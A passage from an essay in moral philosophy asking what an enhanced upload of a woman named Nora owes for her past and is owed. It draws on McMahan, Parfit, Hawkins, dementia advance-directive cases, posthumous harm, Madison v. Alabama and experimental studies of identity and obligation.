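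On McMahan's own view, though, these figures are far too high. He counts a link between two mental states as real only if the same region of the same brain sustains both. If you teach a child that 2 + 2 = 4, her belief resembles yours and yours helped to cause it, but it is not a continuation of yours. An upload's beliefs would be related to the original person's in much the same way, so the multiplier between Nora and her upload would be zero.

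McMahan admits that our reactions to copies are mixed, as they were to the aliens' replica and the kidnappers' scan. He concludes that our uncertainty is about what matters to us, since we would know exactly what was going to happen in such cases.

None of this weakens the successor's interest in its own future. Once it exists, it is strongly connected to that future, and McMahan counts interests that arise later as well as present ones, as he did for the injured fetus. McKerlie (2005), in *The Ethics of Killing*, a review with the same title as the book, points out that counting later interests has a drawback, because time-relative interests will then usually lead to the same conclusions as interests in the ordinary sense. But it also protects the successor, because nobody could justify mistreating it by saying that Nora had little interest in its welfare.

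### Judging the change by the life that follows

A rival approach drops the discount. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) judges a choice by how much good and bad the resulting future would contain for the person, whatever she wants now or wanted in the past. This easily explains why some radical changes are good. Sharon, an invented character, is a painter with severe recurrent depression, which she has come to see as something she must endure to be an artist. A drug would end the depression but change her personality so much that she would give up painting. She would find other work just as fulfilling and sustain loving relationships, which her illness now prevents. Sharon doesn't want the drug, but she would be glad afterwards that she had taken it, and Hawkins thinks it would be good for her.

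In a harder case, Chloe's life is going fairly well when a scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration". It would wipe out her memories, beliefs and values and adjust her personality to improve her wellbeing. If the amount of future good is all that counts, and the scientist is right about the results, Chloe should accept. Hawkins shares the common intuition that she should not.

Hawkins doubts that the woman who woke up would be someone other than Chloe, because of an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Captors tell you that they will erase your mind, fill it with false memories and then torture whoever results. It seems to make sense to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to feel it. It also doesn't help to object that Chloe would have a new character. Sharon's values would change a great deal too, so a test strict enough to rule out the alteration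 might also rule out the drug.

Hawkins appeals instead to what a person loses in the transition. Someone who changes radically may lose her friends, her work and her skills at once, and can take years to replace them. Sharon is young, and her illness is already damaging her relationships, so she has a lot to gain and less to lose. Chloe would need enormous later benefits to make up for what she lost. Hawkins doesn't claim to have solved the problem completely, and allows that the alteration might be worth it for someone whose life was miserable. On her approach, one should also take The Cure, since the alternative is an early death. She accepts that McMahan may be right about how most people feel, but doubts that these feelings matter as much as he thinks.

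The difficulty of transition is a weaker objection to radical enhancement. If the successor thinks a thousand times faster than Nora, it can do ten years' thinking about a new career in under four days, though its friendships would still be slow to rebuild, at least with humans. Greater abilities make much of the transition easier, so if its difficulty is what makes enhancement objectionable, an extreme enhancement could be less objectionable than a moderate one. Many people would feel the opposite. The successor's happiness can only be good for Nora if the successor is Nora. Williams's victim keeps his brain throughout, so his fear is no evidence that Nora survived the upload.

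McMahan also thinks it rational to fear the torture in a version of Williams's example, even though all of the victim's memories and character will be gone. He suggests that our concern about future suffering may depend less on strong links between the earlier and later self than our concern about other parts of wellbeing does. If so, pain needs its own multiplier. A pleasure of 100 might count as 5 while a pain of 100 counts as 60, and someone about to have her own brain enhanced would have more reason to prevent her later self from suffering than to make it happy.

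### A promise to a younger man

Interests concern what is good for someone, but a wish can bind other people even when fulfilling it would benefit nobody now alive. Parfit's young Russian nobleman wants his wife's promise to bind her in this way. He makes her swear never to let him keep his estates from the peasants, and tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the husband who asks her for the land as only his later self.

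We can often ignore what someone asks for later simply because their judgement is clouded. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she can refuse when you beg for one because addiction is affecting your judgement, without thinking that you have become somebody else. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast for a similar reason. But the Russian is calm in middle age, so his wife cannot refuse him for this reason. Parfit argues that if she still thinks he cannot release her from her promise, it must be because she made it, in some sense, to someone else. He compares it to a promise to help a friend's children, made to the friend before he died.

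Parfit does not think that the wife has discovered a second person. Asking when the young man's self ended is like asking when medieval England ended. The answer depends on which changes we find important, so it is risky to rest an obligation on it. Suppose instead that the young man was a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let the peasants have the land, and that by fifty he had become a socialist. Few people would want her to hold him to his earlier view, so some of our sympathy for the wife in Parfit's version probably comes from approving of the young man's ideals.

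### Margo's directive

Doctors face a version of the wife's problem when a patient with dementia has left instructions that she no longer understands. The best-known case comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts how a medical student, Andrew Firlik, met Margo, who had advanced dementia but was "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed an advance directive (instructions for future medical care) refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

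Dworkin thought following the directive would be best for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which reflect a person's judgement of what makes her life good. Teaching well or being a devoted parent might be a critical interest. He held that critical interests matter more, and that when someone can no longer judge her life as a whole, we should go by the judgements she made when she could.

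The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on what she can still care about. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to claim that privacy and dignity affect the wellbeing of many severely impaired patients. If Dresser is right, a happy Margo should get the antibiotics.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that patients like this can still form critical interests. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still hold that some things are worthwhile, can give some reason why, and feel pride or shame about them, even if they cannot assess their lives as a whole. She thinks their present values should guide us as long as they can value things in this way.

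An earlier wish might bind us even if it is not part of anyone's present good. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) discusses Rupina, who wrote a directive like Margo's, knowing that some people with dementia are content. Rupina is now one of them, and she has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins argues that antibiotics would be best for her, because desires she no longer has do not determine what is good for her now. But Hawkins leaves open whether doctors should follow the directive anyway, out of respect for Rupina's autonomy.

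McMahan reaches the same conclusion as Dworkin for a different reason. He treats the healthy woman and the demented patient almost as if they were two people with separate goods, and gives priority to the earlier, fuller life. Ott (2009) objects in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that if the links between the woman and the patient are weak, the directive's authority over the patient should be weak as well. McKerlie adds that weak links should also reduce how much the patient's survival harms the earlier woman. Both objections apply to Nora. If she is too distant from the successor to have a stake in its happiness, it is hard to argue that she has a large stake in how it chooses to live.

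### Where the comparison with enhancement breaks down

All the views above except McMahan's either allow all appeals to earlier values or forbid them all. Franklin-Hall prefers to consider each value separately, because of cases like Ms Bell's. Ms Bell has dementia and enjoys giving away heirlooms that she once thought it important to keep in the family. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about keeping the heirlooms in the family but still cares about making people happy. If her present outlook has sole authority as long as she cares about something, her old value doesn't count. But if she loses the ability to care about anything at 88, the old value counts again. It is hard to believe that her interest in the heirlooms could vanish and return like that.

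He proposes asking whether Ms Bell can still understand and appreciate why she wanted to keep the heirlooms. If she can, it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind, and her new view replaces the old one. If she can't, she has not revised her view. As McKerlie says of such patients, the disease changed their minds for them. The old value is then still hers, although her present concerns also count.

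Unlike Margo, who can no longer review what she used to believe about dementia and dignity, the successor can follow every reason Nora gave, notice mistakes in her thinking and consider arguments she could never have understood. It does not need to remember her life to do this. Franklin-Hall discusses a woman with Hollywood-style amnesia, who forgets her whole past but is otherwise unimpaired. Once somebody tells her what she used to value, she can reconsider it, so her former values do not bear on her present interests.

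| When do a person's earlier values help decide what is good for her now? | What would be best for Margo? | What would be best for the successor, if it is Nora? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Antibiotics, because she enjoys her life | Whatever suits its present interests |
| Once she can no longer judge her life as a whole | Following the directive | Whatever fits its present values |
| Once she can no longer value anything | Following her present values, if she has any | Whatever fits its present values |
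| Once she can no longer review the particular value | A balance of her old and present values | Whatever fits its present values, except where it cannot grasp an old one |

People who disagree about whether to enforce Margo's directive can largely agree about Nora's successor, because an argument for enforcing the directive gives little support to enforcing Nora's wishes against a mind that understands and rejects them.

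The exception in the last row could still matter, because understanding a value takes more than intelligence. Mr Amato, another of Franklin-Hall's characters, walks around his care home half-undressed. He may still have the concept of privacy, but dementia has removed his former feelings about it, and Franklin-Hall does not think he has really changed his mind. Similarly, if the engineers removed the successor's capacity for embarrassment, it might predict exactly when a human would blush but not understand what is so bad about a stranger reading your diary. Unlike Mr Amato, it might be able to restore the feeling temporarily, and it should probably do so before dismissing Nora's wish.

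The reaction that counts should also be the successor's own. In another example, Jay, who abandoned his family, wants his daughter's forgiveness more than anything. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he hears it when he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies before recovering. Hawkins's view implies that the message did him no good, because he was unmoved by it. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had been himself. Similarly, if engineers built the successor so that it could never take Nora's views seriously, its rejection of them would reflect the engineers' choices more than the merits of her wish.

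A successor that isn't Nora is in a different position again. It may understand her values perfectly, but it can't revise them on her behalf, any more than a brilliant biographer can. (Whether it could be a better judge than Nora of what was good for her is a question about its authority.)

### Can an interest outlive its owner?

If Nora no longer exists, it may seem that nobody is left for her wishes to matter to. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once we are dead. By the same reasoning, nobody could harm Nora by reading her diaries after she ceased to exist.

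Feinberg first answered that some of her interests survive her. George Pitcher gave a less paradoxical answer in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), and Feinberg adopted it in *Harm to Others* the same year. On Pitcher's view, the victim is the living woman. If someone is going to read her diaries in thirty years, it is already true that her wish will fail. In the same way, an architect is working in vain if his building will burn down the night before it opens. The fire makes it true of his working days that his effort was wasted, but it does not cause any change in the past.

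Thomas Nagel's example of a betrayed man makes this easier to accept. The man's friends ridicule him behind his back and treat him kindly to his face, and he never finds out. If this is a misfortune for him, then something can be bad for a person who never experiences it. Sceptics can answer that he at least exists when his friends betray him. James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), denies that anyone can harm the dead. Someone who agrees with Taylor can still favour honouring wills and keeping secrets, because living people want to know that others will respect their wishes. On that view, however, breaking Nora's confidence would not wrong her.

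Franklin-Hall describes a case that falls between betrayal and death. A man with dementia has forgotten the last book he wrote, and someone who wants to harm him destroys the manuscript. This plausibly harms him, although he can no longer care about the book. Epicurus's objection doesn't apply, since the man is still alive. The example is less useful for judging Nora's case, because on some views she has no living self for anyone to harm, and on others her living self wants to read the diaries.

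Not every old wish deserves this protection. A boy of six may decide to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but this gives him no reason to do so at fifty if he no longer wants to. His wish was about how his older self should spend a day. It would be similar if Nora had asked that the successor never leave her home town. If the successor were still Nora, it could change its mind, and if it were somebody new, it would be no more bound by her wish than a daughter whose mother wanted her to be a doctor.

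The wish about the diaries is different because it concerned Nora's own life and who would know about it. McMahan's discount applies to goods that would reach her through a later self. The diaries can stay unread without a later self receiving anything, so it doesn't matter here that the successor has only 1.2 percent of her links. If Pitcher is right, her interest in privacy can keep its full strength even if the successor is a complete stranger.

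### What should happen to Nora's diaries?

Real executors have faced similar instructions. Franz Kafka, who died in 1924, left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his diaries, letters and manuscripts unread. Brod published many of them, including *The Trial*. After the poet Philip Larkin died in 1985, his secretary Betty Mackereth shredded his diaries, as he had wanted. Brod may have wronged Kafka even though most readers are glad he published the work. A better defence than their approval is that he had told Kafka beforehand that he would refuse. Nora's solicitor lacks that defence, having promised to burn the diaries.

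If the successor is Nora, it can release the solicitor, just as a woman of fifty who finds her teenage diaries in a box marked "burn this" may read them, even if the girl who wrote the label would have been horrified. The main condition is that the successor can appreciate why Nora wanted privacy and has not just lost the capacity to mind. It should still be careful about publishing what Nora wrote about her brother, who has his own interest in privacy.

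If the successor is somebody new, it cannot release the solicitor from her duty to burn the diaries, even if it is Nora's heir and owns the paper. Its fascination with the diaries gives it no more right to read them than a historian has. Offering to delete its memory of them afterwards would not help, because it would still have read them. The solicitor's duty would not be absolute, however. If one volume contained evidence that the employer was poisoning other workers, she could reasonably keep those pages and burn the rest.

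When it is unclear whether the successor is Nora, her reasons for the wish may help. An accurate upload would have started with her memories of what she wrote, so she can hardly have hoped to hide the contents from it. She more likely wanted to hide them from other people, in which case publishing the diaries would violate her wish far more than reading them in private. But she may have foreseen the twenty steps and wanted to keep her private life from whatever mind resulted from the last one. In that case she was trying to bind her later self, as the Russian was, and the solicitor is in the same position as the Russian's wife.

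For patients with dementia, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining a conversation with the person as she was just before her illness. We let her see and sympathise with her present life, then ask what she would want if she were about to take her later self's place. With an upload, the conversation might be real if the engineers had kept a copy of the file from before the first enhancement and could run it. A Nora who remembered writing the diaries would be far better placed than the successor to release the solicitor. But running the copy would create another mind with its own interests, which might include getting the diaries back.

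## What does the later mind owe for its past, and what do its new abilities add?

Besides her wishes, Nora left debts of $50,000 to her brother and $20,000 to the client she defrauded. When they ask for their money, the successor's lawyers have good reason to play down the links to Nora that they stressed when arguing against her employer.

### Can you make a promise for your later selves?

Parfit noticed that a promise can provide for changes in the person who receives it more easily than for changes in the person who makes it. If an employer promises a pension to Nora and all her later selves, no change in her character can release the employer. But suppose Nora promises her brother that she and all her later selves will repay him. If later selves are somewhat like other people, she may have bound only her present self, just as she could not put her cousin in debt by promising that the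 cousin would pay. Some people already think that only short-term promises carry moral weight, and Parfit thought his view of identity made this more plausible.

So a change of self could cancel debts and leave claims intact, as the successor's lawyers want. But this asymmetry doesn't cover the $200,000. The employer owes that money because it poisoned Nora, not because it promised to pay her, so nobody drew up terms that mention later selves.

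The asymmetry is also a weaker defence against debts than it seems. Parfit himself thought that changing our view of identity threatens promises less than it threatens punishment, perhaps because promising is a human convention. We can shape a convention to suit our purposes, and lenders need one that survives changes in borrowers. When two companies merge, the merged company normally takes on the debts of both, and no court asks whether it has the same character as either one.

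Even a borrower who can't bind her later self can promise to leave enough money to repay the loan. If Nora knew she was going to upload, she could have set aside $50,000 with her solicitor. If she borrowed the money expecting her successor to disown the loan, she wronged her brother at the time, whatever the successor owes him now.

### Can the successor keep the claim and disown the debt?

It seems unfair for the successor to collect Nora's $200,000 and then refuse to pay her brother. The natural principle, that whoever takes the benefits must also take on the burdens, is false when stated so broadly. If Nora gave a friend her piano years before she borrowed anything, the friend owes her brother nothing.

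English property law has a narrower version. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), a court held that people who had bought houses on a Liverpool estate could not use its private roads and drains without paying towards their upkeep, even though they had never signed the original agreement. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords refused to apply the same rule to a homeowner whose predecessor had promised to maintain a roof over part of the cottage next door, because none of the benefits the homeowner enjoyed depended on repairing that roof.

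This narrower principle would stop the successor from keeping a car Nora bought on credit while refusing to pay the instalments. But it doesn't connect the poisoning to the loan, because the employer would owe the $200,000 even if Nora had never borrowed anything.

A better argument for Nora's brother starts from the successor's stated reason for collecting on her claims. If it collects because it is Nora, it owes what Nora owes. If it collects as her heir, her estate pays its creditors before it pays the successor. To keep everything, the successor would need some third relation to Nora, such as psychological continuity without identity, that passes on claims but not debts.

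A relation might reasonably do that, because we need people's consent to burden them far more often than to benefit them. You can set up a trust fund for a newborn, for example, but you can't sign her up for a mortgage. If the successor is somebody new, it never agreed to Nora's loan. But English courts can reverse a gift that someone made to put money out of her creditors' reach, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The consent argument may therefore protect what the successor earns for itself, but it is a poor reason to let the successor keep money that should have gone to Nora's creditors.

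| The employer pays | The successor is Nora | The successor is only her heir | The successor could keep her claim and disown her debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | It keeps $130,000 | It keeps $130,000 | It keeps $200,000 |
| $40,000 | It pays out $40,000 and still owes $30,000 | It pays out $40,000 and owes nothing more | It keeps $40,000 |
| Nothing | It owes $70,000 | It owes nothing | It owes nothing |

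The table covers a case in which Nora had no other property. It shows that whether the successor is Nora matters most when the employer can't pay in full. If the employer goes bankrupt and pays only $40,000, her brother should get about $28,600 and the client about $11,400. If the successor is Nora, she would have to earn the missing $30,000, but an heir would not.

Even Nora might not owe all of it forever. In England, bankruptcy usually frees people from ordinary debts after a year, but not from debts they incurred by fraud. So the law might eventually release her from what she owed her brother, who had trusted her, and leave her owing the client she had cheated.

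### Guilt without memory

The client could get the $20,000 back from the successor whether or not the successor deserves blame, because returning the money is not a punishment. Similarly, someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle usually has to give it back, though nobody blames her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common view that someone is responsible for a past action only if she is the person who did it. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Jeff Sebo argues instead that we can be responsible for actions we didn't perform. He thinks this would make us responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. A gang leader can be responsible for a robbery without entering the bank, because the leader gave the order. But a successor that isn't Nora played no part in the fraud, though it could do wrong itself, such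 as by knowingly spending the proceeds.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke tied responsibility to consciousness of the past. In the chapter on identity in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (reproduced by IntraText), he says that punishing Socrates when awake for thoughts he had only while asleep would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. By the same reasoning, someone who remembered doing something a thousand years ago would be as accountable for it as for what he did a moment ago. Locke also asked how punishment for forgotten actions would differ from "being created miserable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

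On this view, a successor that has completely forgotten the fraud is innocent of it. This is a problem because Nora could then have become innocent by paying the engineers to delete the memory. Locke knew that courts punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they say they can't remember it. He thought this was fair, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence, and that God would correct any mistakes at the Last Judgment. His reasoning doesn't apply to an upload, because the engineers could presumably examine the file and confirm that the memory was gone.

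Locke also saw that one mind might seem to remember what another had done. He trusted that God was too good to let this happen when reward or punishment depended on it, but we can't assume the same of engineers. If they copied Nora's memories of the fraud into a mind that had never met the client, that mind would feel guilty, and Locke's test would wrongly count it as the one who committed the fraud.

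The philosopher Peter Geach called Locke's view "morally repugnant". Parfit, who quotes this, agreed that forgetting a crime is not enough to remove guilt and thought a change of character matters more. He suggested treating a convict who has changed a great deal as we treat a sane accomplice. An accomplice deserves less punishment the smaller his part in the crime, and a convict may deserve less the weaker his links to his earlier self, who committed it. If the links are very weak, he may deserve none. This would also help explain why many legal systems set a time limit on prosecutions.

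If a judge took the proportion literally, a successor with 1.2 percent of Nora's links would serve about three weeks of a five-year sentence. Parfit suggested nothing so precise, and he added that on most accounts of desert we would also need to know what caused the change of character. The cause matters a great deal in Nora's case, because someone who slowly becomes honest out of shame at a fraud has responded to what she did, while someone who has her shame deleted has only made herself harder to blame.

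Punishment can also have purposes that don't depend on desert. Parfit pointed out that the case for reforming or detaining a convict depends on what he is like now. A successor with no wish to cheat anyone would need neither, but there would be good reason to do both to one that had kept Nora's willingness to cheat and could now cheat a million people at once. Deterrence depends on whether people care about what happens to their later selves. If people who plan to upload care about their uploads, the threat of punishing the upload might deter them from cheating before they upload.

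In *Attributability, Answerability, Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker distinguished three kinds of responsibility, which helps separate the kinds of blame that might apply. An action is attributable to you if it reflects your character. You are answerable for it if we can sensibly ask you to justify it. You are accountable for it if others may hold you to a demand that you violated, for instance by resenting you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accountability requires understanding what you did to the other person and being able to identify with the past agent who did it. People with severe dementia generally can't meet these conditions, although we may still be able to attribute some actions and attitudes to them.

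The successor understands moral demands and could probably calculate what the fraud cost the client more accurately than Nora could. But it may be unable to identify with her, and if her greed has gone too, the fraud doesn't reflect its character. It could still explain why she did it, though a good biographer could do the same. If the greed survived the twenty steps, however, the fraud still reflects the successor's character, even if the successor has forgotten it.

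### Punishing a prisoner who can't remember

The leading U.S. decision on punishing a prisoner who has forgotten his crime is the Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019). Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985 and received a death sentence. Decades later, several strokes left him with vascular dementia, and he said he could no longer remember the killing. The Court had already decided that states may not execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding the reason for his execution. It now had to consider whether forgetting the crime was enough to bar an execution, and whether dementia could bar one even if the prisoner had no delusions.

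Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of five, answered no to the first question and yes to the second. You probably don't remember your first day at school, she wrote, but if your mother told you the school had sent you home for hitting a classmate, you would understand. Likewise, someone who has forgotten a murder can learn what he did and see why the state wants to punish him. Memory loss helps a prisoner only if it combines with other problems to prevent this understanding, for example because he forgets each explanation soon after hearing it. Three justices dissented, objecting that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the Court agreed to hear the case.

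The majority sent the case back because the Alabama court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions counted. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Vernon Madison, Alabama Death Row Prisoner with Dementia, Has Died* (2020), Madison had once told his lawyers he was going to move to Florida. He died on death row at 69, before the Alabama court had reconsidered his case.

A prisoner's understanding can also change while he is on death row. Utah's Supreme Court halted the execution of Ralph Menzies in August 2025. PBS's *Utah Supreme Court blocks firing squad execution of prisoner with dementia* reports his lawyer's statement that his dementia had become much worse since his last assessment more than a year earlier. The next evaluation found him incompetent to be executed, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Evaluation Finds Utah Prisoner Ralph Menzies Incompetent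 for Execution*. Improvement should matter too. If a treatment had restored Madison's understanding, the U.S. Supreme Court's test would no longer have protected him.

Nora's successor would easily pass a test of understanding, so the reasoning in *Madison* wouldn't protect it. But passing doesn't show that it deserves punishment. The prosecutors also understood why Alabama wanted to execute Madison, and that didn't make them deserve his sentence. The test applies to someone who has already been convicted, and no one in the case doubted that the man on death row was the man who had killed the officer. In Nora's case, it is disputed whether the successor is the same person as Nora.

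The purpose of punishment also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if punishment expresses society's condemnation to the public, punishing someone with severe dementia may still make some sense, because he doesn't need to understand the message. If the message is for the offender, punishing him may be pointless. The successor could understand the message, but might reasonably reply that it was meant for someone else.

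### Where do people think a debt goes?

Locke wrote that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body, "every one sees" that he would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions. Psychologists have since tested this claim and found that people disagree.

In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) first asked 289 Americans about a patient called J. Just before a serious head injury, J had taken out a $10,000 loan and received a speeding ticket. Surgeons saved J by replacing damaged brain tissue. Some participants read that J then forgot how to swim, and others that J lost all moral conscience. Participants thought losing a conscience did much more to make J a different person than forgetting how to swim did. Yet 87 percent said J still had to repay the loan, and 92 percent said J still had to pay the ticket. These answers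 did not depend on which ability J had lost.

In the next study, 300 people read about Jane and Anne, whose brains surgeons had swapped after a car crash. Jane had earlier taken out a $2,000 loan, promised $2,000 to charity or received a $2,000 tax penalty. Participants decided how much the bank should take from Jane's old account and how much from Anne's. Of the 257 who upheld the obligation, 129 assigned the full amount to Jane's old account, which Protzko and colleagues counted as following the body, and 53 assigned it all to Anne's. The other 75 divided it between the accounts, including 23 who split it equally.

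I doubt all 129 thought the debt followed Jane's body. Someone who thinks Jane went wherever her brain went might also think she still owns her bank account, and so take the money from that account. The results for prison, which doesn't involve an account, give this doubt some support. In one study, 1,500 people chosen to resemble the US adult population considered a case in which John was about to start a prison sentence for cheating on his taxes when he swapped brains with Adam. Among those who correctly answered questions about who now had John's memories, 41 percent would have sent only the man with John's brain to prison, and 11 percent only the man with John's body. For John's fine, the figures were 35 and 26 percent.

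Even so, many people did seem to follow the body. In the last study, 40 percent of the 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers said that John was in the room with his old body, compared with 32 percent of ordinary participants. The professionals were also more likely to assign the body his fine and a contract he had signed to work for a new company. This is surprising because another of the studies found that better-educated people were more likely to follow the mind, at least when deciding who could use a gym membership. Protzko and colleagues suggest that people who enforce obligations for a living may prefer to follow the body because it is easier to identify than a mind.

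None of the participants considered an upload. Every swap left two living people who could pay, but Nora's successor has no human body. Someone who thinks that debts follow the body might say that the brother should seek repayment from Nora's estate, or might decide that only the successor is left to ask for it.

The finding about conscience agrees with earlier research. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people think losing traits like honesty and empathy changes who someone is more than losing memories or preferences does. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they surveyed relatives of patients with brain diseases and found that moral changes were most closely associated with feeling that the patient had become someone else.

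Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that people who say "he's not the same person" may only mean that he is very different. If so, they should still think he owes his debts, and the answers about J's loan support this. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings, *tas pats* for "one and the same" and *toks pats* for "alike". After Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian participants, the participants became more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

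In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) looked instead at what we owe to someone who has changed. They asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone they loved with a stranger's. Both patients would die without an injection, and there was only enough for one. When the swap had not changed anyone's psychology, 7 percent would have saved neither patient. The figure was 23 percent when both had lost their consciences and 5 percent when both had lost their memories.

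A second study asked 288 people which patient they would take home and care for. This time, losing a conscience affected their choice hardly more than losing memories, and neither loss significantly affected whether they thought the patient was still their loved one. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the first result did not repeat. That result might also have little to do with identity, since people could be reluctant to save someone with no conscience simply because he would be dangerous.

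These experiments do little to help the successor's lawyers, who want their client to keep Nora's claims and lose her debts. Most participants thought that a changed patient still had to pay, and some felt that they owed such a patient less. The comparison is rough because caring for a sick relative is very different from repaying a bank. The researchers also didn't ask whether the bank still had to give J her savings.

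### Duties that come with ability

Some of the successor's duties may have nothing to do with Nora. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. An adult who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. Someone who can't get to the pond has no such duty, so gaining new abilities may bring new duties. If other workers are still ill from the employer's poison and the successor could design an antidote in an afternoon, it should, although nobody could have expected that of Nora.

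This duty doesn't depend on any past. A mind that engineers built from nothing yesterday would have it too, if it had the same abilities. The successor also has the duty whether or not it chose those abilities, just as a woman whose parents forced her to take swimming lessons still has to save a drowning child.

In *How Cognitive Enhancement Can Change Our Duties* (2014), Filippo Santoni de Sio, Nadira Faulmüller and Nicole Vincent argue that if drugs that improve concentration or memory became safe and effective, surgeons and pilots might in some circumstances have a duty to take them. This duty to become more able would come from a role they had already taken on. Nora had no patients or passengers, so it would not have required her to become the successor.

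Vincent asks in *Enhancing Responsibility* (2013) whether people with enhanced minds would be more responsible. We blame children and people with serious mental illness less because they are less able to understand and control what they do, so perhaps greater ability increases responsibility. This is doubtful for simple wrongs. A chess grandmaster who steals a coat is no guiltier than any other thief, because an ordinary adult already understands enough about theft to be fully responsible for it. Extra ability matters more when the harm is hard to foresee.

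English law expects more from people who know more. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a worker had died of cancer after years of exposure to mineral oil. The judge said an employer with greater than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions. By the same standard, if the successor released a new drug with a side effect it could have predicted, it could not excuse itself by pointing out that no human chemist would have noticed it.

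But new abilities don't make old actions worse. We judge a doctor's decision in 1980 by what she could have known in 1980, even if she is now a leading expert. If the successor is to blame for Nora's fraud, we should judge the fraud by what Nora understood when she cheated the client, however clearly the successor can now trace the consequences.

New abilities can, however, remove an excuse for not paying a debt. Nora's brother might have let her delay repayment while she was too ill to work, but a successor that can earn $200,000 in a minute does not need the delay. It might also be able to repair damage that Nora could only have apologised for, for example by rebuilding a business that the client lost because of the fraud. These duties depend on both the successor's past and its abilities. A stranger with the same abilities could choose to help some other business, but if the successor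 is Nora, this client has a special claim on its help.

Singer's principle could leave a very able mind with almost no time for itself, since there would nearly always be another disease to cure. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. That would limit what the successor has to give up, but not how much good it has to do. Suppose a fair share is two hours of work a week. If a mind thinks a thousand times faster than a human, it could do 2,000 hours' worth of human thinking in that time, about as many hours as a full-time researcher works in a year. It would be odd for the mind to call this unfair, since it would be giving up no more of its week than anyone else.

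People who paid for the successor's abilities may say that it owes them the use of those abilities. Suppose a hospital financed the last ten steps, and Nora agreed that the resulting mind would spend ten years on medical research. If the successor is Nora, it has a promise to keep, though no decent court would force anyone to spend ten years in a laboratory. If it is someone new, the hospital might compare it to the homeowners in Liverpool, who could not use the roads without paying for them. But unlike the homeowners, who could stop using the roads, the successor can't stop using its mind. It is more like a child whose parents promised her school that she would come back and teach there. The school could ask the parents to pay for breaking the agreement, but it couldn't make the daughter teach.

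## Do greater abilities make a mind's claims stronger?

If greater abilities can add to the successor's duties, they might also add to other people's duties towards it. Its claims could outweigh a human's because it stands to lose more if things go badly, or because it would gain more from each dollar or hour of help. It might also have higher moral status, in which case a benefit to it would count for more than an equal benefit to a human.

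### Equal status, unequal claims

Suppose Nora's brother is asleep in a burning building, and the only computer running the successor is in the next room. A firefighter has time to save only one. The brother can expect 40 more good years and the successor 4,000. In a separate case, a donor has $100,000 to give to one of them. The money would buy either medical care worth 2 good years to the brother or computing time worth 50 to the successor. The table counts each good year as one unit.

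| | Brother | Successor, if its status equals his | Successor, if its status is twice his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue from the fire | 40 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Gift of $100,000 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Help worth 1 unit to either of them | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal status, the successor's claim to rescue is a hundred times as strong as the brother's, and its claim to the gift is 25 times as strong. This is because we counted every unit of benefit equally, whoever gets it. Higher status changes the result only in the last row, where both would benefit by the same amount.

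McMahan's discount for weak links between earlier and later selves would narrow the gap between the brother's and the successor's stakes in the fire. Suppose each one's links to its future self weaken by 1 percent a year. The brother's 40 years are then worth about 33 units to him now, and the successor's 4,000 are worth only about 100, because years beyond the first few centuries count for almost nothing. If the successor keeps changing quickly and its links weaken by 5 percent a year, its stake falls to about 20 units and the firefighter should save the brother.

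How much someone stands to lose may also matter more in deciding whom to rescue than in deciding whom we may kill. Most people think murdering a man of eighty is just as wrong as murdering a man of twenty, although the younger man loses far more.

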